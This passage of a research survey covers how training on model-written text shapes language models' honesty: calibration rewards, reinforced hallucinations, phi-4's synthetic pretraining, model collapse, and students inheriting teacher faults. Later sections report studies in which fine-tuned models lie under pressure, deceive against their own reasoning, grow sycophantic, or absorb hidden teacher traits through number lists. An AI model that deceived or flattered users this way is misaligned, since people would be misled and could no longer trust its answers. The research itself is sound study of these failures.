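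Zhang and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence after every answer. The last column below gives the chance that a right answer got a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | None added | 31.0% | 89.7% | 31% |
| | Self-distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 39% |
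| | Self-distillation, corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% | 60% |
| Using software tools | None added | 64.7% | 97.1% | 40% |
| | Self-distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | 9% |
| | Self-distillation, corrected confidence | 70.6% | 69.9% | 56% |

They describe this as worsening overconfidence, but in their figures the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed, from 59 to 48 points on the science questions, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The more serious problem is in the tool tasks, where the student reported almost 100% confidence in nearly everything, and this confidence no longer helped a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

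In their correction, the student tries each training question several times, and the share it gets right replaces the confidence figure in both its own answer and the teacher's prompt. The student still learns the solution from the teacher but learns how confident to be from its own success rate. This requires a way to check the answers and about eight attempts per question. A student's calibration could also drift from a separate teacher's over a long task, since the two encounter different situations. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that tested whether on-policy distillation reduces this drift.

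Another approach is to trust the teacher only some of the time. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, use the forward divergence for tokens on which the teacher is more confident than the student, and the reverse divergence for other tokens. They can also skip an update when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. GPT-5-Mini graded the students' answers for factual accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100.

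| Teacher and student | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion to 0.1 billion | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion to 0.8 billion | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion to 0.1 billion | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion to 2 billion | 21.6 | 21.1 |
| OpenLLaMA, 7 billion to 3 billion | 33.8 | 35.3 |

The method scored highest on three of the five pairs, never by more than about 2 points, and all the students scored poorly. A confident teacher can be wrong, and even when it is right, the student may not have learned the fact. Choosing tokens by the teacher's confidence can filter out some of the teacher's errors, but it doesn't identify which statements would be honest for the student to make.

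### Paying for accurate confidence

A reward can also pay for calibration directly. The student states a confidence $q$ with its answer, and the reward deducts the squared error of that figure, known as the Brier score:

$$\text{reward} = r - (q - r)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the student's true chance of being right is $p$, the average deduction is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

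which is smallest when $q = p$, so the student does best by stating its real chance. Its average reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the student should still choose the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, the deduction doesn't give it any reason to become less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary right-or-wrong reward with two methods that add a calibration term to the reward, RLCR (2025) and CAR (2026). They also included a second form of self-distillation, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

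| Training of the Qwen model | Science: accuracy | Science: calibration error | Tools: accuracy | Tools: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 74.5% | 0.169 | 65.7% | 0.304 |
| RLCR | 65.8% | 0.143 | 61.9% | 0.175 |
| CAR | 61.6% | 0.151 | 60.2% | 0.181 |
| Self-distillation | 80.6% | 0.157 | 66.2% | 0.298 |
| Self-distillation, corrected confidence | 80.3% | 0.141 | 70.9% | 0.133 |

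Both calibration rewards made the model better calibrated but less accurate. On the tool tasks, RLCR cut calibration error by more than 40% and lowered accuracy by about 4 points, a tradeoff many users would accept. On the science questions, it improved calibration only slightly and lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Since the arithmetic of the rewards gives no reason to expect a loss of accuracy, the cause probably lies in how the training runs behave in practice. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive caution, but they were comparing these rewards with their own method and might have tuned their own more carefully.

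### Learning from one's own false statements

These rewards apply to the final answer and the confidence attached to it. Like a right-or-wrong reward, they don't check the reasoning the student wrote before answering. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examined reasoning traces from models learning to answer factual questions by reinforcement learning, and found that between 25% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement. If the final answer is right, the reward makes the whole trace more likely, including the false parts.

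Atmakuru and Goyal trained six Qwen and Olmo models, each separately on TriviaQA and on questions about a set of stories and articles. GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements from traces with a correct final answer and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one of four options. They then tracked how often the model chose the falsehood before and after the training step that rewarded the trace containing it. For comparison, they did the same with false statements from questions not used in training.

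On average, recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for the others. The probability of the model writing the falsehood also jumped at that training step, so the effect doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format. The effect didn't fade during a second pass through the data, and a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point.

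Whether the model had corrected itself also made almost no difference. Reasoning models often suggest something and then reject it, which is useful in mathematics. But a model that wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then took it back would learn the false statement about as well as one that let it stand, because the reward applies to every token in the trace, including those of the retracted claim. Results for corrected and uncorrected claims differed by at most 0.18 points in any model.

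The effect was generally strongest for the hardest questions. GRPO divides each answer's lead over the group average by the spread of the scores, so if $k$ of $n$ answers are right, each right one gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

That value is 2.6 when one answer in eight is right and 0.4 when seven in eight are. A trace that reaches the right answer to a hard question, along with any false statements in it, therefore gets much more reinforcement than one that reaches the right answer to an easy question.

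In another test, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was now the correct choice. After a falsehood was rewarded, models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often. Atmakuru and Goyal call this a fall in abstention, but choosing "None of the above" means rejecting the options, which isn't quite the same as admitting ignorance. The result shows that the models became more willing to endorse claims they had made up, but not how often they would decline to answer an open question.

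Accuracy on new questions, the usual measure, still rose over two passes, by 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 points on the stories and articles. A developer who checked only final answers would see steady improvement and no sign of the falsehoods. The models produced the false statements themselves, so a student can learn them without a misleading teacher.

### What decides the outcome

When the student writes its own text, training can penalise its guesses, but doesn't do so automatically. Atmakuru and Goyal's models learned from their own traces and still picked up the fabrications in them, because the reward didn't depend on the reasoning. In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, the student also wrote its own answers, and changing only the score for abstaining, from −3 to 0, made it abstain on unfamiliar questions instead of guessing.

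A well-informed model is useful for grading a student model's claims as true or false, because it can catch errors the student can't. Training the student to match its outputs token by token is riskier, because the well-informed model would rarely have written "I don't know" itself. A developer who wants an honest student is therefore probably better off using a strong model as a grader and rewarding abstention more than a wrong guess.

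## Pretraining on model-written text, once and over many generations

In most of the cases so far, developers started with a finished base model and used a teacher only in later training. A teacher can also write text for pretraining, when a model learns most of its facts. Anything the teacher leaves out is hard to add later, since models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and their recall of old ones can get worse. If each model writes the text for the next one, the omissions can build up over generations.

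### How Microsoft trained phi-4

Microsoft released phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, in December 2024. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe the mixture of text used to pretrain it:

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
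| Ordinary web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Models therefore wrote at least 55% of phi-4's training data. The researchers had models turn excerpts from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and reasoning problems, then criticise and revise their own drafts. They also collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct.

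Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text has advantages besides being cheap. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, which a model can't easily predict before working through the problem. A model writes one token at a time, so its text is easier for another model to follow. A model can also restate a fact from a web forum in the style of a chatbot's answer, which makes the fact easier for a model trained on that text to recall in conversation.

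| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o (teacher) | Qwen 2.5 14B | phi-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.1 | 50.6 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 44.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 88.1 | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6 | 90.6 | 72.1 | 67.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 39.4 | 5.4 | 7.6 |

phi-4 beat its teacher on GPQA and MATH but on none of the other 11 tests in the report. Its lead in mathematics is probably real, because it also outscored much larger models on contests held after Microsoft had collected the training data. The teacher's individual answers were not its only source. The most common of several answers is usually more reliable than a single one, the researchers ran tests on synthetic code, and people wrote a good part of the remaining text.

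The report also shows what synthetic text lacks. The researchers trained 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web pages and compared them with phi-3, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The table gives the difference in points.

| Pretraining text | MATH | HumanEval | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +4.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +8.1 | +13.3 | +0.3 | −7.7 |

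The models got better at mathematics and programming and much worse at recalling facts. Abdin and colleagues report that models trained only on synthetic data also hallucinated more. Using rewritten web pages for half of the text removed about half of the drop in TriviaQA score, presumably because a rewritten page keeps many of the original's facts. Microsoft therefore put ordinary web text back into the mixture for phi-4, which scored only 0.7 points below phi-3 on TriviaQA after pretraining.

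### Why phi-4 scored 3 on SimpleQA

The SimpleQA score in the report is not the percentage of right answers. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If $c$ is the share of all questions that a model gets right and $a$ is the share it attempts, the score works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

phi-4's score of 3.0 means that it answered between 1.5% and 3% of the questions correctly, depending on how many it attempted. By the same formula, GPT-4o answered at least 24% correctly. The gap in recall is real, but part of phi-4's low score comes from training that made it more honest.

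Before that training, phi-4 almost never responded that it didn't know, and would make up an answer to a question such as who the 297th-ranked tennis player is. The researchers ran phi-4 several times on each of a set of trivia questions to find out which ones it could answer correctly. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and an impossible variant with its own refusal. For example, it might change "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" to ask about an invented person.

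In supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 learned to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right, and to refuse questions that it usually got wrong or that were impossible. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, marking the correct answer as better than a refusal if phi-4 sometimes got the question right, and a refusal as better than the wrong answer if it sometimes got the question wrong. This avoids the problem Schulman raised, that whoever writes the examples doesn't know which facts the model has learned.

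phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions as this training went on, and its score fell. Abdin and colleagues illustrate why with two hypothetical models:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F1 score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 6% | 94% | 0% | 6.0 | −88 |
| Usually abstains | 3% | 3% | 94% | 5.7 | 0 |

The second model makes 91 fewer false statements per 100 questions but gets a slightly lower score. The real phi-4 still sometimes made up a biography when asked about a plausible but invented name.

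### How much synthetic text helps

phi-4's report compares only a few mixtures. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They took unfiltered web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite some of them, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. The same model also wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. The researchers then compared training on web pages alone, on one kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic.

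Rewritten pages alone were no better than the original web pages, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixing either with web pages worked better. Models trained on large amounts of data reached the same loss five to ten times faster with one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web pages than with web pages alone. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks never did. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text than small ones, and generating the text with a model of more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably help.

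Some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning, since the comparison text was unfiltered and rewriting removes clutter. The study also measured only how well models predicted other text. A model can reach a lower loss by predicting common wording better while learning fewer names and dates, so these results don't contradict phi-4's worse results on TriviaQA.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, measured factual claims directly. The researchers expanded about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The model writing each answer could see the relevant passage, so it didn't have to rely on memory. About 20% of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the student model wouldn't learn to answer every question confidently.

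They trained a set of small models called Baguettotron on this text alone and asked them about 500 subjects from the articles. Another model then compared each claim in their answers with Wikipedia.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Could not be settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron, 0.6 billion parameters | 158 billion | 42% | 11% | 47% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 31% | 16% | 53% |
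| Baguettotron, 13 billion (1 billion active) | 50 billion | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion (1 billion active) | 5.1 trillion | 33% | 7% | 60% |

This test favours Baguettotron, because its training consisted of those same articles, repeated many times. Another test used 600 subjects that were not in its training articles. The larger Baguettotron declined to answer on about 67% of them, and 62% of the checkable claims in its other answers were right. OLMoE, which was trained on web text, declined on 7%, and 81% of its checkable claims were right.

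If each answer contained 10 checkable claims, then across 100 of these subjects Baguettotron would make about 205 true claims and 125 false ones, and OLMoE about 753 true and 177 false. Baguettotron makes fewer false claims in total, but a smaller share of its claims are true. Synthetic pretraining can therefore teach a model to abstain from the start, if the developer writes abstention into the text, but a narrow set of sources still limits what the model knows.

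### How model collapse works

The experiments above used one generation of synthetic text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied model collapse by training each model on the previous model's output. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the language models tended to repeat phrases. One run started with text about medieval architecture and was producing a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

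Three kinds of error can build up. Sampling error arises because a finite sample leaves out some rare events. Expressivity error arises because a model can't represent the data exactly. If the data form two clusters and the model can only fit one bell curve, it will put many of its outputs in the gap between them. Optimisation error comes from the training procedure, which may fit common patterns well and rare ones badly. More data reduces sampling error but not necessarily the other two.

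A bell curve, or Gaussian, shows the effect of sampling error alone. Suppose the real data are test scores with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Each generation draws $n$ scores from the previous model, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these as the next model. The scores in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the calculated variance is on average too small by a factor of $1 - 1/n$. After $t$ generations, the average variance is

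$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

The table uses 100 scores per generation and assumes that the mean stays at 100.

| Generation | Standard deviation | Scores above 115 | Scores above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 11.7 | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 0.3% | about 1 in 40 million |

By generation 100, scores above 115 are about a third as common as at the start, and scores above 130 about a fiftieth as common. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the mean of the distribution it was drawn from. The variance eventually approaches zero, leaving a narrow spike that is typically about one original standard deviation, or 15 points, from the true mean. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias in each variance estimate, but the variance still shrinks towards zero in almost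 every run.

Random sampling alone can make rare facts disappear. If a fact appears $k$ times in a large body of text, and the next model's training text is a random sample of the same size, the chance that the sample omits the fact is about $e^{-k}$. This chance is about 37% if the fact appears once and about 1 in 22,000 if it appears ten times. Once a fact is missing from every source, later generations of models can't recover it by copying.

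Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this account on a very simple language model that predicts each word from the previous two. When trained only on its own output, the model lost about four-fifths of its rare words in 12 generations. A calculation that included only random sampling predicted the share of rare words left at every stage to within 3 percentage points, so random sampling was enough to explain the loss in this model.

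Collapse can also be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text, and that a Gaussian collapses after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. With a huge dataset, sampling alone would therefore take a very large number of generations to erase anything common, though facts stated once or twice would still be at risk.

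### Keeping the original data

Most of the examples above assume that developers discard the old data at each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that replacing the data tends to cause collapse. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse, and this held for several kinds and sizes of model.

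A simple linear model shows why. Suppose that learning from a new batch of data adds an independent error with average squared size $e$. If each generation learns only from the latest batch, the errors add up to $te$ after $t$ generations. If it learns from all the batches so far, the newest is only $1/t$ of the data, so its error counts only $1/t$ as much. The total squared error is then

$$e\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e \approx 1.64\,e$$

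After 100 generations, replacing the data gives an error of $100e$, while keeping the old data gives less than $1.64e$. However, a bounded error can still be larger than the error from human data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulating too much synthetic data produced a worse final model than training only on real data.

A steady supply of new human text also helps. Le repeated the experiment in Shumailov and colleagues' setting, fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text for ten generations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better.

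| New human text in each generation | Final perplexity (47 at the start) | Rare words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

Even a 10% share of real data prevented most of the rise in perplexity. But *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data eventually fails in its setting. The share of original data also shrinks when developers keep all their data, but they then also keep the early synthetic batches, which are still close to the original.

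### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding as showing that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

An example with averages shows how so little could matter. Suppose a developer estimates an average from $n$ measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and a share $s$ of them comes from a model that is off by $\Delta$. The expected squared error is about

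$$\frac{1}{n} + s^2\Delta^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If 1% of the data is synthetic and off by one standard deviation, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 measurements, the two terms are equal. With a million, the error is still very small, but it is about 100 times what it would be with clean data.

This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps reducing them. A model's errors can stop growing and still never fall to the level that clean data would allow. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues found some signs of this second problem in models trained on mixtures with synthetic textbooks, but none in models trained on rewritten web pages.

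Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, that much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of model collapse. They counted eight in the literature, some of which conflict, and concluded that several of the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all earlier data. At one extreme, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as a model putting all its probability on a single token, which a developer could easily avoid and still end up with a model that has lost many rare facts.

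### Checking synthetic text before using it

Developers can also filter out bad synthetic text. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, observe that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. They tested filtering on calculating the eigenvalues of matrices and on summarising news. Models trained on unchecked output collapsed on both tasks, and even imperfect checks prevented the collapse.

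Suppose a share $p$ of a model's statements is true, and a check keeps a share $a$ of the true statements and $b$ of the false ones. The share of true statements after the check is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If 70% of the statements are true and the check keeps 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, 87.5% of the remaining statements are true. Any check that keeps true statements more often than false ones raises the share that are true. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic data beat unchecked data by a wide margin and, in some cases, the full human-written dataset.

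However, the check's mistakes limit this improvement. If the check always accepts a certain misconception, filtering increases that misconception's share of the remaining text. Le cites a result that a checker can raise a model only to the checker's own level. Selection can also stop working over time. In the mathematics experiments in *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on a constant amount of selected output each round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round made them more resistant to this decline.

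A filter's effect also depends on whether it checks for truth or only for plausibility. Le kept the half of a model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the training text had only 5% of the original rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A true statement about an obscure person is improbable text, so this filter removes the content most at risk of being lost.

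*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that a model can in theory avoid collapse by filtering its output with its own confidence scores. Confidence that a claim is true differs from the probability of its wording, so the two results are compatible. Still, this filtering keeps the model's confident mistakes, so the surviving text can be false even if the model avoids collapse.

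### Factual accuracy over generations

Most studies of collapse measure prediction loss or the variety of the text. Neither measures truthfulness, since a model could lose rare words and still make few false claims, or write varied text full of errors. A few studies have measured factual accuracy directly.

Keisha and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. They tested it on 500 MMLU questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. With 100% synthetic text, accuracy fell within a few generations and the model eventually produced gibberish. With smaller shares, accuracy fell later, and the model's answers were often still clear and well-formed but wrong. In the 25% condition, it correctly answered a question about Spanish motives in the Americas at generation 4, then gave a wrong answer with 94%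 probability at generation 6.

That is the pattern most relevant to honesty, but the evidence for it is weak. The study had no comparison model fine-tuned only on human text, so repeated fine-tuning could explain some of the decline. Its figures are also inconsistent. For one set of questions, the text gives average accuracies of 41% to 72%, while the matching chart goes no higher than about 35%.

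Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) made the missing comparison in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, fine-tuning Qwen models on 5,000 medical questions with accompanying research abstracts. They trained each new generation either on the previous model's answers or on the original human answers again. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter model changed between the first generation and the fourth.

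| Measure | Trained on model answers | Trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the diseases named in the reference answer (F1, 0 to 1) | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Match with the chemicals named (F1, 0 to 1) | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Named diseases and chemicals that appear in the abstract | −24 points | +9 points |
| Average answer length | +18 words | −5 words |

The answers grew longer while less of their medical content came from the abstract. Repeated fine-tuning can't explain this, because the comparison model was fine-tuned just as much. But the model may still be correct when it names a disease that the abstract doesn't mention. The test also provides little evidence about recall from memory, because the model could read the abstract.

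Le's experiment is the clearest test of memory. He invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained the 125-million-parameter model for ten generations on a mixture of true statements and the previous model's output. The text mentioned some people more often than others. In some runs, a share of the people moved to another city between generations. Each generation started from either the original pretrained model or the previous generation's model. The table gives average accuracy over the last five generations, with outdated answers in brackets.

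| New human text | Restarted, no moves | Restarted, 20% move | Continued, no moves | Continued, 20% move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% (0%) | 6% (6%) | 36% (0%) | 16% (15%) |
| 30% | 19% (0%) | 15% (5%) | 65% (0%) | 40% (14%) |
| 50% | 32% (0%) | 27% (4%) | 81% (0%) | 59% (12%) |

When no one moved, and the facts therefore stayed the same, a restarted model trained entirely on true statements got about 55% right, while one trained with 30% human text got only 19%. Accuracy on the 200 most frequently mentioned people hardly fell, so the losses were mainly among the others. Part of the gap arose because the second model had fewer true statements to learn from. The continued models gained knowledge over generations, and those with at least 30% human text beat the model trained only on true statements.

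When people moved, the continued models gave more outdated answers because they also retained facts that were no longer true. These errors are particularly hard to catch. Because the answers were once correct, a check for plausibility or against an old reference work would miss them.

Le explains the restarted models with a simple rule. If new human text teaches the model a share $\phi$ of the facts, copying preserves a share $\sigma$ of what the previous model knew, and a share $u$ of the facts changes in each generation, accuracy settles at

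$$q = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}$$

With $\phi = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, accuracy settles at 33% if no facts change and at 29% if a fifth of them change each time. If $\phi$ is zero, accuracy falls to zero whenever copying is imperfect or facts change. With values measured when no one moved, the rule predicted the restarted models' accuracy on people mentioned less often to within about 2 percentage points on average.

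Le counted the city the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the model had no way to abstain. The other two studies didn't measure abstention either. The three studies therefore show that accuracy can fall over generations, but not whether a model that has lost a fact will abstain. phi-4 and Baguettotron abstained more often because their developers trained them to, and no one has tested whether this behavior would persist over several generations of training on model outputs.

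## Falsehoods and dishonest habits passed from teacher to student

Besides losing facts, a student can pick up its teacher's faults, such as overconfidence. Students have also learned to give false answers, to lie under pressure, and to share their teacher's preferences, though nobody can find those preferences in the training text.

### Training on false answers

In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) controlled how much of a training set was false. The Falsity-Controllable (FACO) dataset has about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming, taken from nine existing collections. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation supporting the right answer and another supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Cho fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaMA 2 on five mixtures of true and false examples and ran 16 tests on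 each model.

| False answers in training | Share of answers choosing the right option | Share choosing each wrong option | LLaMA on MMLU | LLaMA 2 on MMLU | LLaMA 2, average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 53.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 8% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| 75% | 25% | 25% | 39.4% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% | 26.5% | 19.7% | 45.7% |

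The second and third columns, which assume four options per question, suggest why LLaMA 2 declined slowly and then collapsed. If a share $f$ of the answers is false and there are $m$ options, the right option gets a share $1-f$ and each wrong one gets $f/(m-1)$. The right option therefore stays the most common until

$$f = \frac{m-1}{m}$$

which is 75% for four options. As Burns and colleagues found, students copy predictable mistakes more readily than random ones, so FACO probably understates the harm from a real teacher's errors.

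LLaMA 2's final MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the prompt included five example questions. A model that avoided the right option whenever it recognised that option, and guessed otherwise, would get this score if it recognised the right option on about 21% of questions. LLaMA 2 therefore still had some of the knowledge it was failing to report. When asked which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun and explained that the Sun provides heat and light.

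Cho describes this as intentional lying. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to pick a wrong option because the answer in every training example was wrong. Retraining it on correct answers restored much, but not all, of the lost performance on most tests.

### How little bad data is enough

FACO's effects spread to subjects outside its training questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising effect, which they called emergent misalignment. Models they fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether emergent misalignment extends to dishonesty.

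The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of examples about code, mathematics and medicine, each with a correct version, a subtly wrong version and a severely wrong version. They then tested the models on three parts of MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. The table shows honesty scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with the severely wrong versions used for fine-tuning. Higher scores mean greater honesty.

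| Training examples | Providing facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.8 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Correct mathematics | 62.8 | 47.2 | 9.4 |
| Wrong mathematics | 36.5 | 46.4 | 2.1 |
| Correct medical advice | 74.5 | 85.6 | 14.6 |
| Wrong medical advice | 32.5 | 98.4 | 9.4 |
| Secure code | 43.1 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Insecure code | 53.3 | 48.0 | 6.3 |

Training on wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice made Qwen much less honest when providing facts. Wrong financial advice had an even larger effect, producing a score of 18.3, compared with 64.2 after correct advice. The other results are mixed. Insecure code left Qwen slightly more honest than secure code did on two of the three parts, but it cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's disinformation score from 71.2 to 36.8. Qwen's statistics score fell sharply even after training on correct examples, so false content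 did not cause most of that fall. Qwen's almost perfect disinformation score after training on wrong medical advice is unlikely to reflect real honesty. The training may instead have changed how the model responded to such requests.

Hu and colleagues then mixed wrong medical advice into 10,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. The Llama model scored 62.8 on providing facts after training on Alpaca alone, 50.4 when 1% of the data (about 100 examples) was bad, and 35.8 when 30% was bad. Its score at 1% was still slightly above the 47.8 it had before any fine-tuning, so the harm at that level is visible only in comparison with training on Alpaca alone. Qwen's score with 1% bad data was a quarter below its original level.

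Results were less clear on a second test, DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with Alpaca alone, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The test has only 180 questions, so a difference of 5 points is about nine answers.

Ordinary capability tests did not detect the problem. Llama's MMLU score was 69.8% with clean data and 69.5% with 20% bad data. In separate tests, models trained only on wrong examples also became less willing to admit that they couldn't answer unanswerable questions. Willingness to admit ignorance is closer to the kind of honesty at issue when a student copies a teacher that knows more than it does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the same laboratory, found that adding bad examples raised dishonesty on both tests in all four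 models it examined.

Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can also make it more deceptive if the graders who select those outputs favour harmful answers. Hu and colleagues had Llama act as a therapist for simulated users and fine-tuned it on the 10,000 conversations that the users rated highest. They varied the share of users who were biased towards harmful advice, such as encouragement to start drinking again. The deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased and 36.5% when all were. The effect of a small biased minority is uncertain, because the rate was 30.5% when a tenth were biased but 28.8% when a fifth were.

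These broad effects may occur because one general change fits the training data more easily than many specific ones. A student could reproduce wrong medical advice by learning hundreds of separate false claims, or by becoming more likely to generate claims that its earlier training contradicts. The general change lowers the loss on every example at once.

### Warmer replies and more mistakes

Training text can make a student less accurate even when it adds no falsehoods. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had replies rewritten with instructions to reassure users, validate their feelings and sound like a close friend, while keeping every factual detail the same. After training on the warmer replies, models made more factual errors and were more sycophantic.

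These models became less accurate as they learned to sound kind, whereas the copies of ChatGPT had learned to sound authoritative without becoming more accurate. Accuracy likely fell because a model trained to validate feelings also starts to validate beliefs, much as people comforting a friend often avoid contradicting them. If so, checking each training reply for factual errors would not catch the problem.

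### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it often says "owl".

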